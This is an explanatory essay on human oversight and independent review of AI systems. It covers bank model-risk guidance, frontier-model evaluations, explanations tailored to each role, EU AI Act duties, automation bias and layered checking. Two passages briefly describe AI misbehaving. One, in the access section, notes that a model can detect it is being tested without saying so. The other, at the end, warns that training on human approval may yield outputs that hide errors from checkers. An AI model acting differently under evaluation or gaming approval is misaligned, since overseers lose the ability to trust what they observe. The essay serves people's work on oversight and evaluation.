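A reviewer can find a serious flaw and still achieve nothing if the company ignores it. US bank regulators addressed this problem in their 2011 guidance on the statistical models that banks use for decisions such as whom to lend to. In that guidance, known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve called for *effective challenge*, critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

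Evaluators need independence, expertise and the power to act on what they find. A hospital manager who championed the CT software has the influence to suspend it but little incentive to find fault with it. An administrator with no stake in the purchase may not know enough statistics to notice that the test included only 20 bleeds from one scanner. A visiting academic may notice immediately but be unable to make the hospital act.

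The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The new text, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the concept of effective challenge but lists its elements as expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change. "Independence" is arguably narrower than SR 11-7's "incentives", since an independent reviewer may have no reason to favor the model but also no reason to examine it closely.

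The new guidance also has limited force and scope. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly, so the guidance doesn't formally apply to a bank's chatbots or coding agents. The OCC (2026), another US bank regulator, has a separate framework for bank examiners that covers agents and includes a section on "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge".

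Outside reviewers of the most advanced AI models often lack influence. Barrett and colleagues were independent and knowledgeable, but DeepMind didn't have to answer their objections. AISI has more access and staff, but says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. It can't count on access either. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to test the next model may also hesitate to publish a harsh report on the current one.

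### The cost of doubt

Critics can object that standing doubt will become a ritual in which companies fill in forms to satisfy reviewers and nobody learns anything. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes how this could happen under the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that there is a stop button and that the staff have heard about automation bias. A hospital could meet both requirements even if its radiologists caught none of the software's errors.

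The alternative is to watch people oversee the system and count how many errors they catch. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace or the next version of the software. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. But a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong, so a reviewer who uses checklists should also run experiments at a few sites that passed, to find out whether people there catch the system's errors.

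Reviewers can also doubt out of habit. Someone who objects to every system doesn't help a decision-maker tell good ones from bad. Some of the objections to DeepMind's case, such as the argument that behavioral tests alone can't justify a high-stakes release, would apply to almost any AI developer today. If correct, they are a reason for the whole field to change how it tests its systems, but they provide little evidence about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is riskier than its competitors.

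A more serious worry is that doubt can block useful systems. If a reviewer requires a system to pass ten independent tests, each of which wrongly fails 5% of safe systems, about 40% of safe systems will fail at least once. A reviewer who keeps adding tests will eventually reject nearly everything. Rejecting the CT software would also do harm, because in the multi-center study it found 12 bleeds that radiologists missed. Reviewers should therefore say before testing what result would satisfy them, and state what evidence would resolve each objection.

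Evaluators and auditors should also match their effort to the possible harm, as the Federal Reserve and Barrett and colleagues recommend. Suppose, using invented figures, that a review like the one of DeepMind's case costs $80,000 in staff time and that a wrong approval could lead to a $1 billion loss. The review is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 1 in 12,500. But if the company delays a release by three months to wait for the review, and the delay costs $100 million, the review would have to lower the chance by about ten percentage points.

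Delay may therefore matter far more than the reviewers' pay. Six people working full-time could put in the same hours in about three weeks. Barrett and colleagues note that with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing definitions and risk analysis, instead of spending weeks reconstructing them. They consider it an open question whether reviews can keep up with commercial release schedules.

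### Access and independence

Reviewers need access to the system that people will use, including its tools, safeguards and any memory it keeps between tasks. An evaluator of the CT software should also choose some of the test scans and keep them from the company. For an AI agent, evaluators need full records of its actions and written reasoning. They may also need to examine its internal state, or have someone they trust do so, because a model can detect that it is being tested without mentioning it in writing.

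Developers can have legitimate reasons, such as security or competition, to keep some of this evidence secret. Barrett and colleagues propose that they should at least disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. Reviewers would get more access when the decision is more critical. Public readers would then know which part of the argument they have to take on trust.

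Reviewers are independent if they don't lose money, work or future access when they reach an unwelcome conclusion. A company can pay for a review without compromising it if the fee doesn't depend on the verdict and the reviewers can publish their findings. For the findings to have any influence, someone with the power to delay the release should have to respond to each serious objection in writing, explaining either how the problem was fixed or why the remaining risk is acceptable.

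## Should explanations and documentation be different for each role?

The argument for tailoring explanations is that people in different roles ask different questions. An outside evaluator may need a list of every test the CT company ran, but a patient who wants to know what happened to them would learn little from it. In a fictional example, the software flags a possible bleed, the radiologist disagrees, and a later scan shows that the radiologist was right. The patient had moved, which left streaks on the image that looked like blood. Each person could get a different account of that flag.

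| Person | Question | Account of the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the software company | Why did it fail? | Version 4.2 scored the spot at 0.62, above the cutoff of 0.50. Without the streaks, the score fell to 0.21. Similar streaks appear in 31 of the last 400 false alarms. |
| Hospital manager | Will it work here? | In the last 1,000 scans, 96 of 210 flags were right. When the patient had moved, 6 of 40 were right. |
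| Radiologist | Should I accept this flag? | Possible bleed, left side, marked on image 12. The patient moved. About 15% of flags on such scans are right. |
| Senior radiologist | Was the reading right? | The first radiologist recorded no bleed before seeing the flag and kept that reading afterwards. The original images and the later scan are in the file. |
| Outside evaluator | Is the tool good enough? | This is one of 114 false alarms on 900 scans without a bleed. The log gives the software version, scanner and diagnosis for each scan, and lists the scans that the count leaves out. |
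| Patient | Did they treat me fairly? | Software marked a possible bleed on your scan, so a radiologist looked at it sooner. The radiologist found no bleeding, and your later scan confirmed this. To question the result, call the radiology department. |

Giving everyone the full record would be simpler but would waste a lot of time. If each flag's record is 200 words long, a radiologist reading 240 words a minute would need almost three hours to read the records for all 210 flags. Reading a 20-word version of each would take about 18 minutes. The short versions are safe only if they all come from the same record, so that they don't contradict each other and anyone who doubts one can look up the full record.

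*Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list for language models. Developers need to see which parts of the input and which internal processes produced an output. Auditors need logs and justifications they can reproduce, doctors need a clear rationale and an indication of uncertainty, and patients need everyday words. The list calls the patient an "end user", but in the CT example the end user is the radiologist, so the same role label can cover very different people.

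### The case against sorting people by role

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue that a single role often covers people with different needs. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" in Hong and colleagues' scheme, and both could be "executors" in Tomsett and colleagues' scheme, but they need different explanations because they know different things. Roles can also separate people who want the same thing. Researchers usually assume that only the people who build a model need to debug it, but an auditor might want the same details, and activists might want to try their own test cases. People's needs also change as they get used to a system, even if their job stays the same.

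Suresh and colleagues don't think ranking people from novice to expert works either. They cite a study in which clinicians asked for a basic introduction to AI. Because the clinicians had used other medical technology, they already understood that the AI's output would be imperfect, and they could suggest cases to test it on.

"Beyond Expertise and Roles" proposes describing people by their knowledge and their needs. Knowledge can be *formal* (from textbooks and courses), *instrumental* (from using tools) or *personal* (from experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting, such as the hospital and the society around it. A radiologist has formal knowledge of how blood looks on a scan and may also have personal knowledge from a bleed they once missed. A patient with no medical training may know that a surgeon left a metal clip in their head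 ten years ago, which could explain a bright spot on the scan that puzzles everyone else.

Needs have three levels: long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. For example, a radiologist's goal might be to use the software safely, which requires the objective of learning when its flags are unreliable. The immediate task might be to compare one flag with others on scans where the patient moved. An outside evaluator could have the same task for a different reason, so one display could serve both.

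Suresh and colleagues tested the framework on 58 papers about explaining AI systems and found that it could describe the people and needs in all of them. This shows that the vocabulary is flexible, but not that explanations chosen this way help anyone make better decisions. The framework would also be hard to apply literally. It covers three kinds of knowledge about three subjects, and a person may have or lack each of the nine combinations. That makes 512 possible profiles before considering anyone's goals, too many for a company to write a separate explanation of a flag for each.

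A reasonable compromise is to let a person's role determine what an explanation covers and their knowledge determine how it is worded. Every radiologist has to decide whether to accept the flag, so they all need to know where it is and how often such flags are right. Only those who know something about machine learning could make much use of the raw score of 0.62, and they should be able to see it with a click. Roles are also more practical than knowledge for assigning duties, because a law can require "the deployer" to keep records, but it would be hard to enforce a duty on whoever has instrumental knowledge of the data.

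### What people in different positions want

Limited evidence suggests that audiences differ. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven people who develop AI systems or manage their development, and seven people who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, mostly about job applications.

Three practitioners thought that explaining a recommendation helps people judge its quality. Another disagreed, saying that people trust planes without knowing how they work. The decision subjects expected little from explanations. Some found them too complicated, and one said that anyone with time to study an explanation could have made the decision without the AI. Three practitioners also thought it important to be open about how their teams prepare data and build systems. None of the decision subjects mentioned this.

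The two groups also wanted different kinds of interaction with a system. Practitioners wanted users to be able to explore it and ask for more explanation, while decision subjects wanted to influence the result. One decision subject wished for a chance to negotiate and say, "Hey, but look at this and that". Several felt that the AI had reduced them to a statistic or filtered them out. If patients feel the same way, the phone number at the end of the patient's account may matter more to them than any of its information about the software.

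Members of both groups said that their trust in an AI system depends on the people behind it. For example, five of the seven decision subjects cared who had issued a system's safety certificate. An explanation for a patient could therefore be more useful if it named the radiologist who checked the scan.

Fourteen interviews can reveal concerns that researchers had overlooked, but not how common those concerns are. Vereschak and colleagues recruited partly through friends and colleagues, and four of the seven decision subjects worked in software or engineering. None of the seven described a medical decision. They also hadn't encountered the systems that the practitioners worked on, so some of the disagreement may come from having different systems in mind.

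### How training changes the reading of an explanation

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) gave the same explanations to people with and without training in AI. The participants were 96 students taking an AI course at a US university and 83 workers with no knowledge of programming or AI, recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education.

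Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and needing robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that took identical actions, succeeding in some videos and failing in others. One robot gave reasons for each move in ordinary language. Another only announced its moves, for example "I will move right". The third displayed unlabeled numbers, which were the software's estimates of how good each possible move was. All three robots used these estimates to choose their moves. Participants then ranked the robots by how intelligent, understandable and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and how much they deserved a second chance after failing.

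Both groups generally preferred the robot that gave reasons. The AI students considered the robot with numbers more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. One student explained that the numbers showed it was calculating something, while the announcements showed no sign of decision-making. People without AI training found all three robots about equally intelligent, but ranked the robot with numbers last on the other four qualities. One participant in this group judged it intelligent because they couldn't understand its output.

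Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, and that the AI students were more prone to it. The participants' comments support this, but the rankings are weaker evidence because the robot with numbers ranked lowest across all participants and qualities. Participants didn't have to decide whether to follow a robot's advice, so the experiment measured impressions rather than over-reliance. The groups also differed in more than training, since one consisted of university students and the other of paid online workers.

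The study is still a useful warning to developers who assume that raw numbers are the honest choice for a technical audience. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiment were similarly lenient toward charts they didn't fully understand. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), an earlier discussion of the robot study, points out that the researchers showed the numbers in good faith, but a company could use manipulated numbers to win unearned trust.

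The same number can mean different things to people in different roles. Ehsan and colleagues cite fieldwork in which business analysts used an accuracy score to judge whether a system was good or bad, while data scientists wanted to know what kinds of errors it made. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the CT software would be right about 88% of the time, but software that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time. The hospital manager, like the engineer, therefore needs separate counts of missed bleeds and false alarms.

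Some information seems to be useful to almost everyone. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 online workers checked facts with an AI's advice. Some saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, some an explanation of its uncertainty, and some only an uncertainty score. Participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they saw an explanation. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while those who relied on it less tended to use the evidence.

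What people find useful doesn't always make them more accurate, but in Jain and colleagues' experiment, evidence without a verdict did improve fact-checking. For the CT software, the evidence is the scan, and every version of the explanation should make it easy to find. Most patients can't read a scan, but they can take it to another doctor.

### Explanations that adapt automatically

Language models make it easy to rewrite one explanation for many readers. In *PONTE*, Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for two models, one that predicts diabetes and one that predicts whether a borrower will default. A standard explanation tool first calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction and which changes to the inputs would have reversed it. A language model then turns the results into text.

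Four settings between 0 and 1 control how technical, long, analytical and advice-oriented the text is. They start from the profile of a typical reader, such as a patient or a clinician, and change with the reader's comments. For example, if a reader finds the text far too technical, the technical setting might drop from 0.5 to 0.3 for the next draft.

The system checks each draft before the reader sees it. A program compares the numbers in the draft with the explanation tool's output and makes sure that the draft mentions every input that would have to change. Another language model grades the style. If a draft fails, the system writes a new one, up to ten times.

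The checks helped. With one language model, 80% of unchecked drafts about diabetes mentioned everything they should have, compared with 99% of checked ones. With another, the checks raised the share of drafts in the intended style from 39% to 94%. The numbers were right 96% to 99% of the time in unchecked drafts, and all of them matched after the checks. Even a small error rate matters when a hospital needs several versions. If each of the six accounts in the CT example had an independent 3% chance of containing a wrong number, about 17% of flags would come with at least one faulty account.

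But they matched the explanation tool's output, which may misrepresent the model. Vineis and colleagues assume the tool is reliable. If it isn't, rewriting its explanation for a particular reader makes the text more convincing but no more accurate.

The words around a correct number can also be wrong. Suppose the tool reports that the area with the streaks contributed 70% of the CT software's score. A draft for the patient might falsely say that the software "saw blood" there, and a radiologist might mistake the 70% for the chance of a bleed. A check that only compares numbers would miss both errors.

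The setting for advice carries a similar risk. The tool might find that the diabetes model would have predicted a low risk if a patient's blood sugar had been 20 points lower. A more advice-oriented draft could tell the patient to lower their blood sugar by 20 points to avoid diabetes, which doesn't follow, because the finding is only about the model. The system can look up supporting claims in approved medical literature, which should catch some bad advice, but the literature can't show why this model made this prediction.

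Vineis and colleagues tested the system on very few people. Three evaluators gave feedback on drafts while playing assigned roles. Another 17 people, nine of them with a computer science background, rated finished texts while imagining they were patients, clinicians, loan applicants or bank officers. The raters mostly recognized the intended style and found the texts clear. The study didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions or noticed when a prediction was wrong, and Vineis and colleagues leave effects on behavior to future work.

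A hospital that wants to use such a system could limit the damage by having a program fill in the most important facts from the record, such as the location of the flag, how often similar flags are right and who made the final decision. The language model would write only the text around them. The hospital should also test the explanations on cases the software got wrong. If radiologists accept 20 of 50 false flags with a plain explanation and 30 of 50 with an adapted one, the adapted version is doing harm, even if radiologists prefer it.

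Companies could also tailor explanations to age, personality or other individual traits. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) set out to test whether these traits are related to how people use, understand and trust explanations. Vineis and colleagues cite the study to caution against personalizing explanations in minute detail and to support focusing on broad roles and the needs of each field.

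### What EU law requires for each role

The European Union's AI Act requires different information for different roles. It calls a developer that puts a system on the market under its own name a "provider". The European Commission expected high-risk systems to make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market, and the Act imposes the following duties for them.

| Article | Who has the duty | Who it serves | What it requires |
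|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures |
| 14 | Provider | People who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand, override and stop the system and remain aware of automation bias |
| 26 | Deployer | Overseers, the provider and people affected | Trained overseers with real authority, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months |
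| 86 | Deployer | People affected by a decision | On request, an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

Most of these duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the duties of providers and deployers now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group, so the later date would normally apply to the CT software. However, providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's *AI literacy*, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly.

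Article 13 would require the company to give the hospital much of what it needs to plan a test, including how accurate the software is, which foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. If the company knows that movement causes false alarms, it should say so in the instructions. The company can't say how often patients at this hospital move, so the instructions don't replace a local test.

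Article 11 requires a longer technical file for authorities and the bodies that certify products. The July amendments simplify documentation duties for small and some mid-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This will save those companies work but may leave reviewers with less to examine.

### Whether awareness of automation bias is enough

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time an EU law has named a cognitive bias, and they doubt that awareness will be enough. A provider could treat this as a duty to display a notice, but in the chest X-ray research described earlier, clinicians followed incorrect advice even though they had been warned that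 the system could be unreliable.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least shouldn't fall on that party alone. Automation bias also depends on workload, fatigue and training, which the hospital controls, not the CT company. But Article 26, which sets out the hospital's duties, doesn't mention the bias. They think courts could interpret the requirement that overseers have the necessary training and support to cover it. Giving radiologists fewer scans could also reduce the bias without making them more aware of it, so a rule about awareness misses some of the best remedies.

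Proving a violation would be hard. If a radiologist approves one wrong result, nobody can tell from that case whether they deferred to the software or misjudged a difficult scan. Sometimes people don't agree on what the right result was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, but picking one more woman would make the rates equal. An overseer who lets the result stand may be deferring to the machine or may reasonably think the numbers are too small to show unfairness.

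Emphasizing automation bias too much could also lead people to reject good advice. A provider worried about liability might design the software to make radiologists doubt every flag, and the hospital and its patients would be harmed when radiologists dismissed real bleeds.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and should also cover other biases. They also argue that a notice alone doesn't satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective. They consider testing each oversight arrangement for bias a possible gold standard, though too expensive to require for every high-risk system. But a hospital that already plants known errors to measure how many its reviewers catch would have most of the necessary evidence at little extra cost.

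### What the patient can find out

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of a high-risk system. The right applies when the system's output contributed to a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, credit and education. Because the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

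Medical devices as a category are not on that list, so a rejected job applicant may have a right to an explanation when a patient whose bleed was missed does not. The list does include systems for emergency patient triage, and software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list could arguably qualify. A hospital would do better to offer the explanation anyway than to argue about whether its software qualifies.

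Companies can also take a system off the high-risk list if they judge that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports a human decision. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias undermines this exception, because people may follow a system that is only supposed to support them. The people affected could then lose the right to an explanation because the exception is based on the assumption that a human is really deciding.

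Even where Article 86 applies, it gives people an explanation, not the new decision that Vereschak and colleagues' decision subjects wanted. EU data protection law goes further by generally prohibiting decisions made solely by automated means, with some exceptions. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it decisively. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organization could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still have made an automated decision under data protection law.

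### Documentation for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies, called *downstream providers*, build into their own products. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that marks each item with its intended readers: the EU's AI Office, national authorities, or downstream providers.

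Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model to draft radiology reports. As a downstream provider, it would learn the model's intended uses, the kinds of input it accepts, how to integrate it, and what type of data it was trained on. Other items on the form are only for regulators, who have to request them. These include the reasons for the main design choices, the computing power and energy used in training, and the methods for detecting bias in the data.

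Developers understandably want to keep some of this information from companies that may also be competitors, and a company that uses a model to draft radiology reports doesn't need the energy figures. But it has good reason to ask how the developer looked for bias, since a model trained mostly on reports about adults might describe children's scans badly. It may have to negotiate for that information in its contract.

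The form has no category for the hospital, the radiologist or the patient. They learn what the model's developer disclosed only if the downstream company passes it on in its own instructions. A hospital that buys the report-drafting product should therefore ask which limitations the model's developer disclosed, and check that the company either includes each one in the instructions or can show why it no longer applies.

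## Do several layers of human checking add up?

Several people may have a chance to catch an error by the CT software before it harms a patient. The radiologist may notice it, a senior radiologist may find it in an audit, and a regulator may see that similar errors keep happening. Each extra check adds more safety if the checkers miss different errors and stay just as careful when they know others are also checking.

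### Three kinds of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. People in the *real-time* layer check individual outputs and correct them before they do harm. People in the *systemic* layer look for patterns across many outputs, then change the software, the training or the workflow to prevent future errors. People in the *compliance* layer enforce laws and contracts. For head CT scans, the layers look roughly like this:

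| Layer | People | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists reading scans | The scan, the software's marks and confidence scores, the patient's history | Override a result, get a second opinion, alert the stroke team |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety staff, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Restrict or suspend the software, change protocols, require retraining |
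| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse event reports, negligence claims | Order corrections, impose penalties, withdraw certification |

Some problems can be detected at only one layer of checking. Suppose the hospital reads 20,000 scans a year, and the software errs on 6% of the 2,000 from a new scanner but only 2% of the rest. If ten radiologists share the work equally, each reads about 17 scans a month from the new scanner and sees about one error a month in them, rather than one every three months. Few would notice the difference. A safety team that pooled three months of results from the new scanner would find about 30 errors where it expected 10, which is very unlikely to be chance.

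The safety team can't rely only on a log of overrides for this, because the log doesn't include errors that the radiologists miss. The team also needs evidence such as later scans of the same patients.

Gaube and colleagues developed the framework at a research seminar and tried it on paper with four cases: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role showed that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other. They list the same risk for the senior radiologists and safety staff in the radiology case. Documenting roles this way can reveal gaps in a plan, but they didn't test whether organizations with these layers catch more errors.

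### The arithmetic of layers

As with a developer's tests, the failure rates of several checkers multiply if they make mistakes independently. If three people check the same output and each catches 70% of the errors that reach them, the share that gets past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Small changes in the assumptions make a big difference:

| Assumption | Errors that get through | Out of 400 a year |
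|---|---|---|
| Three independent checkers each catch 70% | 2.7% | 11 |
| Each relaxes to 50% because the others exist | 12.5% | 50 |
| Each catches 70% of visible errors, but 20% of errors are invisible to all three | 22% | 89 |

If checkers become less careful because others are also checking, they can cancel the whole benefit of having more than one. Three people who each catch 33% of errors let through about as many as one person who catches 70%. It can be sensible for one person to check less when the other checks are good, but not for everyone to do so.

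If some errors are invisible to everyone, adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps. A fourth checker would reduce the number of errors in the last row only from 89 to 83. Giving the original three information, such as the patient's surgical history, that makes half of the invisible errors detectable would reduce that number from 89 to 50.

This multiplication doesn't describe Gaube and colleagues' layers very well, because only the real-time layer checks each output as it appears. The other layers mainly change how many errors occur in future. If the safety team cut the error rate on the new scanner from 6% to 2%, 80 fewer errors a year would reach the radiologists, however alert they were.

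### Why checkers fail together

Checkers tend to miss the same errors when they share training or information. Two radiologists who trained at the same hospital may both have learned to dismiss bright spots near a surgical clip. If the radiologist and the senior radiologist both read the same AI-written summary of a patient's history, neither will learn about an operation it leaves out. If a hospital and a regulator both rely on the vendor's test data, they will overlook a weakness in patients the vendor never tested. Gaube and colleagues list dependence on vendors as a constraint on the systemic layer.

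A hospital can test for shared failures by giving the same 100 planted errors to two radiologists separately. Suppose each catches 70. If they miss errors independently, both should miss about 9 of the same errors. If 20 of the errors are invisible to both and they miss the rest independently, that number rises to about 21. Each radiologist still catches 70, so a hospital that looked only at their individual catch rates couldn't tell the difference. It should examine the errors that both missed, because these may have a common cause that it can fix.

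Checkers can also anchor on each other's answers, as they do on an AI's. A senior radiologist who sees a colleague's reading before making their own may repeat its mistakes, and the agreement between the two will then look like stronger evidence than it is.

### Experiments on shared checking

Two people watching the same system may not catch more errors than one person would. Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether crews are less prone to automation bias than individuals. The experiment, described in Skitka's report for NASA, used the same flight simulation and monitoring aid as the study of students working alone. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

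The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations. On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the wrong recommendations, and a second person made no detectable difference to either number. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, a pair would miss only about 10%. But the co-pilots were busy with arithmetic and couldn't press the buttons themselves, so a second person with nothing else to do might have helped more.

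Skitka also tested some simpler remedies. Students who had learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify the aid's recommendations and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had no clear effect. This gives some support to the EU AI Act's emphasis on awareness of automation bias, but only for cases where the machine gives a wrong recommendation.

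*Social loafing* is the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people also do this when their teammate is a machine. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which a robot had already marked defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session but missed five in the last quarter.

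Students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of these five defects, and students who worked after the robot found 3.30. The researchers blurred the pictures except for a small window that followed the mouse, so they could measure how much of each board the students examined. Both groups uncovered about 90% of the board area, took about the same time and rated their own effort similarly. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot looked at the defects without really taking them in. If so, a hospital couldn't detect the problem by logging how long radiologists spend on each scan.

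The result is suggestive but far from certain. It rests on five defects and a small group of students, and the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance on a test that allowed for an effect in either direction. The researchers also had the robot move over some boards without inspecting anything and prepared the marks themselves, so the experiment measures how people respond to a teammate they believe is reliable.

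Even with some loafing, the second check was worth having. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left those marks in place, they and the robot together found about 98%, compared with about 80% for students working alone. That left an average of 1.7 defects, but only 0.8 would have remained if the students had found as many of the robot's misses as those working alone did. Someone who multiplied the robot's failure rate by that of students working alone would therefore have expected fewer than half as many defects to get through as actually did.

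Cymek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who learned that the first was nearly always right checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who worked alone. A log would have revealed the problem in this case, since the second checkers skipped checks.

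According to the research that Cymek and colleagues review, people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their teammate performs well, and when their work duplicates someone else's. All three conditions apply to a senior radiologist who rereads routine scans after a good radiologist has read them with good software. The hospital wants the first radiologist to perform well, but it can address the other two conditions by measuring each person's catch rate separately and giving the senior radiologist a different job from the first reader's.

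### Correcting a decision afterward

Johann Laux, one of the researchers behind the three-layer framework, calls overseers *first-degree* if they can change a decision before it takes effect and *second-degree* if they correct it afterward. First-degree overseers include the radiologist who decides whether to accept a flag and, arguably, the developer who sets the score at which the software raises one. A senior radiologist who audits yesterday's reports is a second-degree overseer.

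A late correction may prevent much less harm than an early one. Suppose radiologists let 120 errors a year through, and a next-day audit finds 84 of them (70%). If a third of those 84 patients have already been harmed, the audit protects only 56 people, or 47% of the 120. But second-degree overseers have more time and may have better evidence, such as a later scan. They are also better placed to notice that a first-degree overseer has become careless.

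Second-degree overseers can also be careless, or depend on the company they are supposed to audit. Laux therefore recommends *institutionalised distrust*, which means designing overseers' jobs assuming they may lack competence or have bad incentives. The idea comes from democratic theory. People can trust a democratic government partly because elections, courts and the separation of powers limit the damage a bad one can do.

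Laux derives six principles from this:

- Organizations have to justify their oversight arrangements, ideally with evidence that the overseers can do the job.
- Overseers' appointments expire, so that an auditor doesn't come to depend on one client.
- Groups make important decisions.
- No single institution holds all the power.
- People can challenge decisions and hold overseers to account.
- The process is transparent.

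Some of these principles conflict. An auditor who has to move on after two years takes their knowledge of the system with them. Group decisions also don't always reduce errors. The EU AI Act will require at least two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. Laux points out that two people are usually too few for their errors to cancel out, and that larger groups can amplify errors. Skitka's crews are another reason to expect little from a second person who watches alongside the first. Two people who judge the match separately are more likely to catch each other's mistakes.

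Laux argues from political theory, mainly about public institutions, and doesn't test the principles on working overseers. The most useful principle seems to be requiring evidence that overseers are competent, because this would expose a check that fails for any reason, including loafing.

Distrust of overseers can also backfire if they feel threatened by it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn that people who have to file a report whenever they override an AI may let errors stand if they don't think they could explain themselves well. Almog's freelancers instead rejected good advice when an evaluator could see how often they took it. A hospital could avoid encouraging either response by asking radiologists for a short explanation in a random sample of cases, whether or not they agreed with the software.

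### Who should carry the burden

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users now carry almost all the burden of oversight and that developers and deployers should take on much more of it. Users have to get their own work done while judging whether each of an agent's steps is safe. The paper adds that overseeing an agent leaves users with less practice at the task itself, which over time makes them worse at judging the agent's work.

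*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a related objection about public agencies. An agency can promote an algorithm as better than people, then defend it against criticism by pointing to the people who check it. Frontline staff take the blame for errors that mostly result from how others designed the system or why they introduced it.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build interfaces that help people think, for example by asking for the user's own view first, grouping related actions for review, or requiring explicit verification before a consequential step. They want deployers to schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them practice without AI, plant known errors and audit past decisions. Deployers should also make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving an output. Many of these measures work even when the reviewer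 is too tired to notice a problem. If a radiologist misses several planted errors in an afternoon, the hospital can give them a break, even if they don't feel they need one.

They also raise a version of Bowkis and colleagues' concern about training AI on human approval. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training may produce more such outputs, and the share of errors that no checker can see would gradually rise. The paper doesn't measure whether this happens.

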